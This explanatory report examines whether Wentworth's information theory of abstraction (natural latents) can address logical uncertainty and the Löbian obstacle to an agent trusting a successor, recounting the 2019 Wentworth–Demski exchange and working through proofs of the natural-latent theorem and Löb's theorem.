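# What the information theory of abstraction can and cannot say about logical uncertainty and Löbian self-trust

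## What is the question, and why was abstraction expected to answer it?

Natural latents and Löbian self-trust are two subjects in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised or artificial reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. The theory of natural latents uses probability and information theory to describe when two reasoners who make the same predictions must also share concepts. Löbian self-trust, named after the logician Martin Löb, is about when a reasoner that acts on proofs may believe whatever it, or a successor built like it, will prove. The hope of using the first subject to make progress on the second dates from 2019. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on the difference between two ways of not knowing something.

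When someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a hand, a bystander cannot work out which side is up by thinking; somebody has to lift the hand. This is empirical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that computation alone could settle, such as the decimal digit of pi in position 10²⁴, which nobody has computed. The definition of pi fixes the digit, and a short program would print it if it could run for long enough. Without that computation, the bystander can only guess, with one chance in ten of being right.

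*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. An agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of its universe and still be unsure of nearly everything that follows from them. Standard Bayesian reasoning cannot describe such an agent because it assumes logical omniscience. A Bayesian starts with probabilities over possible worlds, rules out the worlds that observation excludes, and is assumed to know every consequence of every belief. The web version of one chapter, *Embedded World-Models*, compares probability to a pair of scales with possible worlds as the weights, and logic to a tree that grows from its axioms and never finishes growing. A reasoner who has not worked out what a hypothesis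 implies does not know which side of the scales to put it on.

### Terms from information theory and from logic

The entropy of an uncertain quantity X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over its possible values, measures in bits how uncertain X is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. If a friend looks at a hidden fair coin and always reports it correctly, H(coin|report) is 0. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, it is about 0.47 bits. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how much Y reveals about X. The report carries 1 bit about the coin if the friend is always right, and about 0.53 bits if the friend is wrong one time in ten.

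In logic, a formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a list of axioms and mechanical rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a machine can check it. For example, suppose S means "the next number after" and two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Then S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)), which proves that 1 + 1 = 2.

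Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. It has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, along with the principle of induction, and it proves, for instance, that x + y = y + x for all whole numbers. PA can also express statements about its own proofs. Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so we can number them and treat "some number codes a PA-proof of sentence P" as a statement about whole numbers. The formula that expresses this in PA is called the provability predicate and is written □P. For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) states that some number codes a PA-proof of 1 + 1 = 2. PA proves both □(1 + 1 = 2) and 1 + 1 = 2, but they are different sentences.

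To trust its own reasoning, an agent that relies on PA would like to know that whatever PA proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") only for sentences P that it already proves.

### The claim that abstraction comes first

In MIRI's survey, Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. One plays a video game from outside it and can hold every possible version of the game in mind. The other is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world, and made of the same materials. They sort the embedded agent's difficulties into four clusters, which they stress are entangled. Logical uncertainty falls under world-models. Trust in one's successors falls under robust delegation and includes the tiling problem, in which an agent tries to make sure its future selves will serve its present goals.

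John Wentworth, an independent researcher, proposed a single approach to all four. His essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) opens with the claim that "problems of agents embedded in their environment mostly reduce to problems of abstraction". He offered this as an intuition worth explaining and said he was not trying to prove it.

Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to predict some aspects of it reliably. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from the number of molecules and their average energy, without tracking each molecule. A chip designer treats a cluster of transistors as a logic gate and reads both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as zero. A person who says "I'm going to play tennis" leaves out the court, the racket and the opponent, but a friend can still guess much of what they'll be doing. Wentworth also includes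 a mathematical example, generalizing from "1 + 1 = 2" and "2 + 2 = 4" to "n + n = 2n". He treats exact abstractions like this one as an unusual case with no fuzziness, and expects a theory of the fuzzy cases to include them.

An agent's model of the world, its map, is part of the world, the territory, and is much smaller. Unless a short description can capture the territory completely, the map must leave things out. To be useful it must still predict something, so it has to leave things out selectively, which is abstraction. This raises several fairly concrete problems. Given how a cartographer works, which questions can we answer from the finished street map? Given a class of questions, what is the smallest map sufficient to answer them? How should a builder combine a street map with a map of the water mains when deciding where to dig?

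Self-reference comes in because the map is itself part of the territory, where other things can react to it. Wentworth imagines a troll in New York's transport department who checks Google's traffic map and quickly closes roads to make it wrong. The map can also become wrong without malice, since a route that it recommends to everyone will fill with cars. Demski and Garrabrant give a purer form of the problem, in which a cartographer must draw the final course of a road, but the construction crew will see the drawing and intends to build the road somewhere else. They compare the cartographer's position to the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true".

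Wentworth's remedy is for the map-maker to randomise. For example, suppose 1,000 drivers choose between routes A and B, each of which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If the map shows A as clear, with a 10-minute trip, everyone takes it and the trip lasts 20 minutes. If the map-maker instead sends each driver to A or B at random, about 500 end up on each, both trips last about 15 minutes, and a published forecast of 15 minutes comes true. Game theory calls this a Nash equilibrium, because no driver would gain by being the only one to switch.

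The troll is a harder case than the essay allows for. If he waits until the map is published and then closes whichever road it shows as clear, choosing that road at random doesn't protect against him. Randomising helps if he knows the odds but not the result of the draw. It also helps if the map-maker publishes the odds instead of the result, in which case an even split between two roads is the forecast he can discredit least.

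Nobody has yet specified what the map-maker is trying to achieve. Wentworth expects a theory of maps that do not refer to themselves to settle what makes a map good, and he expects the same standard to apply to maps that do refer to themselves. This is his main reason for putting abstraction before embedded agency. The essay gives grounds for wanting such a standard, but no example of one that still works when maps refer to themselves.

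Decision-making adds further requirements. An agent has to ask what would happen if it took actions that it will not take, so Wentworth wants both map and territory to be causal models, in which one can change a variable and follow the effects. The agent must also be able to find its own computations on the map. Because agents have parts that may themselves be agents, he wants the whole theory to be computable, without oracles or objects that provably exist but that nobody can construct. That requirement is hard to reconcile with logical omniscience, since no program can work out every consequence of a rich enough set of beliefs. A commenter on the essay added that in some games of imperfect information, finding a nearly optimal abstraction takes at least as much computation as solving the full game.

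Late in the essay, Wentworth turns to self-reasoning, self-improvement and tiling, which he describes as "hard mode". The territory now contains the whole process that makes the map, and the agent wants to improve that process. It has written its goals in terms of the old map. Can it translate them safely into the new one, and did they correspond to anything in the territory to begin with? Wentworth assigns these questions to level 2, which asks what happens when an agent changes its own map-making process. Level 1 has to come first. It consists of a theory of abstraction between causal models, including models that contain a copy of themselves, and an account of which map-making processes succeed.

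Wentworth allows exceptions to the claim. An agent can improve itself by rewriting its code to run faster without changing what it computes, or it can modify its own decision theory, and neither problem inherently involves abstraction. His intuition is that such problems are usually easier than those about self-referential maps. His essay mentions tiling but not Löb's theorem, so he does not consider whether the obstacle to trusting a successor's proofs is a problem about self-referential maps or one of the exceptions. If it is one of the exceptions, it is hard to see why it would be easy.

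### The exchange with Demski

Abram Demski, co-author of the MIRI survey, questioned the step about payoffs in the comments. He pointed out that a map's value lies partly in its effects on the territory, so a map-maker has to watch for self-fulfilling prophecies. A standard of accuracy that works when nothing reacts to the map can be exploited once something does. For example, a traffic map that showed every road in the city as closed, and somehow caused the closures, would have a perfect record. Demski therefore doubted that the standard from the simpler case would carry over, and he referred Wentworth to the philosopher Hilary Greaves's paper *Epistemic Decision Theory*, which explores the problem.

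His larger worry was that self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief is. Ordinarily, one can treat statements as true or false and assign them probabilities, but paradoxes of self-reference might require a logic with a different notion of truth-value. Demski's example was the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device, and that answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. The randomness prevents the paradox, but Demski questioned whether a probability of one half that expresses ignorance is the same kind of thing as one that a reasoner must adopt because any firm belief would refute itself. Reflective oracles also require unlimited computing power, so an agent that relies on one is logically omniscient.

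Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem. He was more confident than Demski that the answer would still look like probability, but thought it needed an interpretation that covered both randomness from ignorance and randomness used as strategy. To suggest where that interpretation might come from, he offered a puzzle in which someone rolls two dice, looks at them, and then tries to forget everything about their sum while remembering as much else as possible. He said the best method requires randomising one's own beliefs, and Demski replied that he did not yet see why.

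Another commenter proposed that after rolling a 3 and a 5, you draw a random pair of dice values for every other possible total, then remember only that the roll was one of the eleven pairs on the list. Wentworth added that you should weight each pair by the ordinary probability of its total, so that a total of 7 still has probability 6/36.

The memory has to be randomised if it is to hide the sum and still record something about the roll. The argument for this is original and not from the exchange. Suppose the memory followed a fixed rule. A sum of 2 can come only from a pair of ones, so the memory would have only one possible content for that sum. To reveal nothing about the sum, it would need the same content for every other sum, and then it would record nothing. The contents of the randomised list are independent of the sum, yet anyone who later learned the sum could read the exact roll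 off the list. The memory therefore keeps H(roll|sum), about 1.9 of the 5.2 bits in the roll, and no memory that hides the sum can keep more.

A kind of deliberate randomness therefore arises from forgetting alone, with no troll and no self-reference, as Wentworth wanted to suggest. But this only weakly supports the wider claim, because the dice involve only empirical uncertainty and the puzzle has no bearing on what a reasoner should believe about its own proofs.

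Demski granted that a theory built for other purposes can turn out to behave well under self-reference. Logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time, turned out to handle many statements about itself well. The philosopher Hartry Field began with the sorites paradox (how many grains make a heap?), developed a logic of vagueness and arrived at a theory of self-referential truth. But Demski observed that both required large concessions. Logical induction had to leave the Bayesian paradigm, and Field had to give up classical logic along with some intuitions about maps and territories. These precedents support Wentworth's strategy but count against his forecast, because they suggest that one may reach self-reference by working on something else, but may have to abandon the tools one started with.

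The two then disagreed about what an agent is. Wentworth pictures the universe as an enormous circuit and an agent as a finite piece of it that takes in information, computes for a while and produces one well-chosen output. Demski prefers to think of an agent as something more like a flow through a fluid, because of logical uncertainty. A reasoner that has not worked out all the consequences of its beliefs cannot count on getting any single decision right, by almost any standard, but we can ask that it improve over time. A theory of rational but limited agents would then have to describe how they update, and could specify little about their choices at any one moment. His example was again logical induction, whose probabilities violate the laws of probability at every finite stage and approach them only in the long run.

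Wentworth conceded much of this, including that robust delegation is central and that a full theory must eventually be dynamic, but he disagreed about the order of work. He argued that researchers should first understand the one-shot agent and then ask what processes produce such agents, just as people recognised that cats pursue goals, and knew roughly which ones, long before anyone had heard of evolution. He did not expect significant progress from working in the opposite order.

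Demski thought that the cat example showed less than this, and noted that Wentworth's own analysis of a single-celled organism compared it to gradient descent, a process of step-by-step improvement. He also thought that the static picture had already received most of the attention, so easier discoveries were probably elsewhere. But he admitted that his own side's theories about the long run tend to avoid finite problems, and he had at times called one-shot rationality the hard case himself. Nobody had found a satisfying static account of a reasoner that lacks logical omniscience. He told Wentworth that studying abstraction in the static setting was not a mistake, but that they still had real disagreements.

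For self-trust, Demski has the stronger case in this part of the argument. Trusting a successor means judging its reasoning before it happens, when one cannot yet work out the results. A logically omniscient agent has all the results from the beginning, so a snapshot of it includes none that are still to come. A static theory could still be useful, but it would have to be a theory of limited reasoners, which Demski said nobody had.

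### What became of the plan

Wentworth built a static theory of abstraction. In *Natural Latents* (2025), which presents the theory's current form, Wentworth and Lorell consider two Bayesian agents who make all the same predictions but explain the observations with different hidden variables. They ask when one agent can be sure of being able to express its variables in terms of the other's. The answer involves natural latents, which are variables that can be determined from any single observation and given which the observations are independent of one another.

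Mathematics was harder to include than the 2019 essay had suggested. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview with Filan, Wentworth said that his formulation was entirely about probabilistic independence and did not handle mathematical abstractions, such as the concept of a group, at all. He expected it to generalise once someone found the right language, probably category theory. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), his annual account of his research, he named this corner case, abstraction without uncertainty, as in pure mathematics, as the biggest thing still missing.

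The same document explains his attachment to information theory. If engineers make sure that the radio signal leaking from a secure device has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever eavesdropper may still extract something with subtler statistics. If they make sure that it has zero mutual information with those signals, no cleverness will help. Wentworth wants definitions for the study of agents that hold up as well as this under pressure. (The guarantee is a strong one because mutual information takes no account of how much computation the eavesdropper can afford.)

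Tiling reappears in altered form in *The Plan − 2023 Version*. Wentworth asks for a mathematical test that could find the things in a simulated world that robustly copy themselves, as a bacterium does. He guesses that about 80% of that problem is saying accurately what makes one thing a copy of another, which is a question about abstraction. But an agent may recognise a perfect copy of itself and still have no grounds to trust it. In the standard example of the Löbian obstacle, both agents reason in PA with identical axioms and rules, so there is no puzzle about copying. Wentworth listed embedded tiling agents among the problems to take up after a hoped-for "grand theorem" linking the concepts inside trained systems to structures in their environment.

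No one has proved that theorem yet. John Wentworth writes in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that natural latents are arguably the only rigorous starting point for understanding abstraction so far, and that he now works mainly on finding the next one. The bottlenecks he lists include how to represent high-level information, where laws such as the gas laws come from, and how trained networks encode the structure of their surroundings, but not self-reference or logical uncertainty. Level 2 of the 2019 plan therefore remains untested, and the case for it has to be judged from the mathematics of the two theories.

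### The question in exact form

Suppose an agent that acts only on what PA proves is deciding whether to build a successor that does the same. To approve the successor without checking each of its proofs, the agent needs □P → P for every sentence P on which the successor might act. The theory of natural latents instead uses random variables, a joint probability distribution over them, and entropies computed from that distribution. Does any condition in the published theory bear on whether the agent may accept □P → P?

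If none does, the reason may simply be that the theory starts from Bayesian agents, which are logically omniscient. An extension might then make the connection. It could assign probabilities to sentences that PA leaves undecided, use the changing beliefs of a computable reasoner, count only the information that a limited reasoner can extract, or measure information by program length instead of probability. The remaining possibility is a formal barrier, a proof that conditions of this type cannot distinguish an agent that is entitled to trust its successor from one that is not. A barrier that also held for every extension would refute Wentworth's 2019 claim, but finding that the present theory does not cover self-trust need not, because he always expected that part to come later.

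## What does the theory of natural latents assume and prove?

Wentworth and Lorell call their two Bayesian agents Alice and Bob. Each has a model with at least two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two regions of a gas, and a hidden variable, or latent, that explains them. Their latents may be entirely different, but Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible pair of observations. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

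The philosopher W. V. O. Quine famously argued that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures, so agreement about predictions does not by itself produce agreement about concepts. In practice, concepts do seem to converge. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already picked out most of the likely meanings. Wentworth and Lorell want a mathematical guarantee of this convergence, so that a scientist could check that a concept will still make sense in theories nobody has thought of yet.

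### Mediation and redundancy

In a gas at equilibrium in a closed box, two small chunks that are far apart carry information about each other if you don't know the temperature, because fast molecules in one are evidence of fast molecules in the other. Once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other, because chaotic collisions have scrambled any finer connection.

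A latent L mediates between two observables X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given L, so that p(x₁, x₂ | l) = p(x₁ | l) p(x₂ | l) for every value l. To allow for approximation, Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. They compare the true distribution with the one that would hold if the observables were exactly independent given L. For two observables, the divergence equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₂|L), which is the average amount of information X₁ gives about X₂ when L is already known. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, 2026) uses this form of the condition, in which L mediates to within ε if I(X₁;X₂|L) ≤ ε.

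Temperature is also redundant, because measuring either chunk alone is enough to estimate it precisely. A latent L is exactly redundant if L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. It is redundant to within ε if H(L|X₁) ≤ ε and H(L|X₂) ≤ ε. In this example, L has to be the temperature rounded to a sensible number of decimal places, since no chunk reveals all of them. An earlier post on the theory, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, left open whether a small conditional entropy means that some function of the observable equals L with high probability. It does, because by a standard inequality the best guess of L is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits.

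A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. Either condition is trivial to satisfy without the other, as Harwood notes in an informal research update. A constant is perfectly redundant, because either variable alone determines its value, but it accounts for none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂, so its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂). A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly, because someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. But X₂ may not determine X₁, so the copy's redundancy error is H(X₁|X₂). For the fair coin and the friend who misreports it one time in ten, a constant has a mediation error of about 0.53 bits and a copy of the coin has a redundancy error of about 0.47 bits.

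### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem of the paper connects two variables that may come from different models. Let M be a variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, and let R be a variable that is redundant over them. Then someone who knows M can have little uncertainty about R:

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

The first term on the right is the mediation error and the other two are the redundancy errors. If all three are zero, M determines R. Intuitively, each observable carries R, and anything the observables share has to pass through M, so M must carry R too.

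The proof below uses the definition I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C) and three rules. The first is the chain rule, I(A;B,C|D) = I(A;B|D) + I(A;C|B,D), which means that the information B and C together give about A is what B gives plus what C adds. The second is symmetry, I(A;B|C) = I(B;A|C). The third is non-negativity, which means that entropy and mutual information are never below zero. It follows that extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so H(A|B,C) ≤ H(A|C).

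1. By the definition, H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|M,X₁).
2. By non-negativity, H(R|M,X₁) ≤ H(R|X₁), which is one of the redundancy errors. The other term from step 1, I(R;X₁|M), still needs a bound.
3. By symmetry, I(R;X₁|M) = I(X₁;R|M).
4. By the chain rule, I(X₁;R,X₂|M) = I(X₁;R|M) + I(X₁;X₂|M,R). By non-negativity the last term is at least zero, so I(X₁;R|M) ≤ I(X₁;R,X₂|M).
5. By the chain rule with R and X₂ in the opposite order, I(X₁;R,X₂|M) = I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(X₁;R|M,X₂). The first of these terms is the mediation error.
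6. By symmetry and the definition, I(X₁;R|M,X₂) = H(R|M,X₂) − H(R|M,X₁,X₂). By non-negativity this is at most H(R|M,X₂), which is at most H(R|X₂), the other redundancy error.

Adding up the bounds from steps 2, 5 and 6 gives the theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell's proof uses a diagram with an arrow from M to each observable. They attach a copy of R to each observable, which adds an error equal to that observable's redundancy error. M then separates two copies of the same variable, which is possible only if M determines R. Their method needs two observables because it needs two copies of R and attaches only one to each observable. In either version, the proof works with a replacement for entropy only if the replacement obeys the same rules, or something close to them. Symmetry is the rule most likely to fail, because some measures of information for limited reasoners lack it.

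Because a natural latent is redundant, every mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that any other contains at least as much information. Because it is also a mediator, it determines every redundant variable and is the largest of those. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label their values. If the latents are approximate, each has a small entropy given the other.

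### Guaranteed translatability

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observables, and each of their latents mediates between X₁ and X₂. Then Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half is the theorem just proved, with Bob's latent as M and Alice's as R. For the "only if" half, Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use. He might use a copy of X₁ or a copy of X₂, since both are mediators. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ and a function of X₂, which is what redundancy means. Her latent mediates by assumption, so it is a natural latent. The argument also works for approximations. If the entropy of Alice's latent is at most ε given any mediator, then it is at most ε given X₁ alone and at most ε given X₂ alone.

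The "only if" half would fail if Alice's latent did not have to mediate. She could then choose a constant, which is a function of everything, and guarantee its translation even though it carries no information about the world. The result also concerns only guaranteed translation. If Bob happens to use the same latent as Alice, translation is easy whether or not that latent is natural.

The theorem gives conditions under which a scientist's concepts carry over to a new theory. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory has latents that account for all the interactions between those parts. If the old theory's concepts are natural latents over the two parts, the new theory's latents determine them, roughly as general relativity has to reproduce Newtonian gravity in the right limit. An agent's successor could take Bob's place, but the theorem would then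 guarantee only that the agent's concepts keep their meaning, not that the successor's proofs are sound.

The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it puts no limit on how long that function would take to compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a related gap when they say that agents who want to communicate still have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which latents.

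### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. By Wentworth and Lorell's test, an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them, meaning an equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) that holds with probability 1. Redundancy requires such a constraint, and mediation requires that the observables be independent given its value. Conversely, if the observables are independent given that value, the value is a natural latent.

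For example, suppose a dealer chooses a red-backed or a blue-backed pack by tossing a fair coin, draws a card from it, puts the card back, shuffles and draws again. The two cards have backs of the same colour, and their faces are independent given that colour. The colour is an exact natural latent and contains 1 bit. If the dealer doesn't put the first card back, the second card cannot have the same face. The colour is still perfectly redundant but has a mediation error of log₂(52/51), or about 0.028 bits.

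The coin and the friend's unreliable report fail the test. All four combinations of coin and report can occur, so the only functions of each that always agree are constants, and conditioning on a constant leaves the coin and the report dependent. By the same reasoning, whenever every combination of values has some chance of occurring, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables were already independent, in which case there is no dependence for it to explain. This is why the approximate version matters in practice. Two chunks of gas could in principle yield wildly different estimates of the temperature, but this is so improbable that they come very close to satisfying the constraint that their estimates agree.

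### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and does the same. The batches are X₁ and X₂, the bias is M, and the median of the first batch is R.

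The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so its redundancy error is also zero. The second batch usually has the same median. Wentworth and Lorell sum over all 1,001² pairs of head counts and find that H(R|X₂) is 0.058 bits. They check this with a rough argument. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Only a bias within about 0.03 of one half leaves much uncertainty about the median, and such biases make up about 6% of the range. With up to 1 bit of uncertainty in 6% of cases, the average should be about 0.06 bits.

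They then apply the theorem with 0.058 as the bound for both redundancy errors, and conclude that the bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate, as in the numbered steps, halves the bound to 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits, an improvement they leave as an exercise.

The estimates in this paragraph are original to this report and rely on a normal approximation. The two batches have different medians about 1.8% of the time. Someone who knew the exact bias would still have about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the first median, so the bound of 0.058 is fairly tight. But the median is not a natural latent, because it accounts for less than 1 of the about 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share, which leaves a mediation error of about 2.9 bits. The batches share this information because each one reveals a good deal about the coin's bias.

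The bias itself mediates perfectly, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly, so it isn't redundant in the sense defined above. It comes closer to satisfying a weaker condition, that each batch alone provides nearly all the information about the latent that the two batches provide together. Formally, I(L;X₁|X₂) and I(L;X₂|X₁) must both be small. For the bias, each is about half a bit. Longer batches hardly change that figure, but they share more information, so the approximation improves only relative to the amount shared.

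Variables that mediate and satisfy this weaker condition are stochastic natural latents, and those that mediate and satisfy the original one are deterministic. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that whenever a stochastic one exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable errors. Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw in the proof. In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof, checked by the program Lean, in which the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's. Others have since reduced that factor to less than 7.

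### What the theorems take for granted

All the variables belong to one fixed probability space, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability assigned to each part of it. Each outcome determines the values of X₁, X₂ and both latents. Alice's and Bob's latents come from different models, but any joint distribution that agrees with both models can be used to combine them, because each error term in the theorem involves the observables and only one of the latents. However, the set of possible outcomes must be specified at the start and cannot change while the agents think.

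The agents must also obey the probability axioms in full, since the three rules in the proof depend on them. Suppose a reasoner thinks statements A and B are each as likely to be true as false. If it learns whether A is true, it becomes certain that B has the same truth-value. But it hasn't noticed that the reverse also holds, so if it learns whether B is true, it stays at even odds on A. By the definition of mutual information, A then reveals 1 bit about B, while B reveals nothing about A. Mutual information is no longer symmetric, so steps 3 and 6 of the proof fail. A person who hasn't finished thinking can easily hold these beliefs, even though no joint distribution could produce them.

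Finally, Alice and Bob have to agree about the observables, and near agreement may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a channel carries messages of a million random bits. Alice is almost sure the output always equals the input, while Bob is almost sure it is noise unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The whole message is a natural latent for Alice and a constant is a natural latent for Bob, both with errors of around a billionth of a bit. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits, although the divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. In a more general version, the gap between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence.

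Commenters on the post doubted that this is a defect. One compared it to a clever experiment that decides between two theories of the brain, where the result may take few bits to report but ought to change the researchers' concepts drastically. The channel example supports this view, because a single message that arrived intact would convert Bob at once. The post suggests measuring the distance between agents differently, or requiring latents to survive small updates. A later addition to the post proves that one way of constructing latents carries over between similar distributions, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. A version of the theory based on program length may also be less fragile in this respect. The theorems as Wentworth and Lorell state them in 2025 require Alice and Bob to have exactly the same distribution over the observables. Two agents who have worked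 out different amounts of what their beliefs imply will not usually meet that requirement.

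## Why can an agent that acts on proofs not trust a successor like itself?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot trust another agent in the obvious way, even if the other is an exact copy with the same axioms and rules of inference. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The "tiling" in their title refers to the repeating pattern that appears when an agent approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, and so on.

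### The inference that the agent needs

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant, and its goal is to keep a tank below 300 degrees. It reasons in a theory T, which consists of PA and axioms describing the plant. It takes an action only if it has proved in T that the tank will then stay below 300 degrees. Its engineers offer a replacement that uses the same theory and the same rule but finds proofs faster. Installing the replacement is itself an action, so the agent must first prove in T that the tank will stay below 300 degrees if it installs the replacement.

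Let P be the sentence "if the replacement opens valve 7, the tank stays below 300 degrees", and let □ now refer to proofs in T. The agent can read the replacement's code and reason as follows:

1. If the replacement opens valve 7, it has found a proof of P in T.
2. So □P is true.
3. So P is true, and the tank stays below 300 degrees.

Step 1 follows from the code, and step 2 only restates it. Step 3 requires □P → P, an instance of soundness for T. The agent has to prove this in T, because it has no other theory to reason with.

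The agent could skip step 3 if it proved P directly. But if it had to do this in advance for each action, the successor could do only what the agent had already worked out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt what they call the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting each of its actions, because a successor worth building will find solutions that its builder did not.

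When announcing the draft, Yudkowsky argued for using proofs because statistical testing leaves a separate chance of disaster at every self-modification. If each of a million modifications had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the probability that the goals would survive all of them would be only about 37%. Proofs avoid this repeated risk if their axioms are true. Yudkowsky compared the model, which he did not offer as a realistic design, to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. He argued that someone who could not give even that description would be confused about chess.

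### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem applies to PA and to any extension of it whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The agent can therefore prove a soundness instance only for a statement it can already prove, so it doesn't need the instance. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem, as its example. If PA could prove the seemingly safe claim that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof in PA, then PA could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

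The proof of the theorem relies on three properties of the provability predicate:

- **Necessitation:** if T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify any finite check.
- **Distribution:** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone who has proofs of A → B and of A can join them into a proof of B, and T can prove this.
- **Positive introspection:** T proves □A → □□A. This is the first property again, but now as a theorem of T.

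The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's coding of sentences as numbers makes it possible to construct, for any P, a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". More exactly, T proves L ↔ (□L → P). Suppose that T also proves □P → P. Then T proves each of these lines in turn:

1. L → (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), by necessitation from line 1.
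3. □L → □(□L → P), by distribution from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), by distribution again.
5. □L → □□L, by positive introspection.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □P → P, by assumption.
8. □L → P, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because L is equivalent to line 8.
10. □L, by necessitation from line 9.
11. P, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any P whatever. The assumption comes in only at line 7, and from there P follows quickly.

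A shorter proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose again that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves ¬P → ¬□P ("if P is false, then P has no proof"). Adding ¬P to T as an axiom gives a larger theory that proves ¬□P, the statement that T does not prove P. But T fails to prove P exactly when the larger theory is consistent, since deriving a contradiction from ¬P is a way of proving P, and T can prove this equivalence. The larger theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that T can derive a contradiction from ¬P, so T proves P.

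Conversely, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes. If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P is the statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this statement, it would also prove the contradiction.

### Chains of trust that run out

An agent could take the missing statements as axioms. The soundness schema for PA consists of all its soundness instances, including general ones of the form "for every n, if PA proves A(n), then A(n)". Let PA₁ be PA together with this schema. An agent that uses PA₁ can approve a successor that uses PA, but Löb's theorem also applies to PA₁, so the agent cannot approve a successor that uses PA₁. Approving that successor would require PA₂, which adds the soundness schema for PA₁.

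In general, each agent has to give its successor a weaker theory. An agent with PA₃ can approve one with PA₂, which can approve one with PA₁, which can approve one with PA, and the chain ends there. Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end. Let PA_ω contain the schemas for PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on. An agent with PA_ω can approve a successor at any of these levels, but it has to pick one, and if it picks PA₁₀₀₀, a thousand further steps remain. Logicians continue the series beyond PA_ω with larger infinite numbers, called ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

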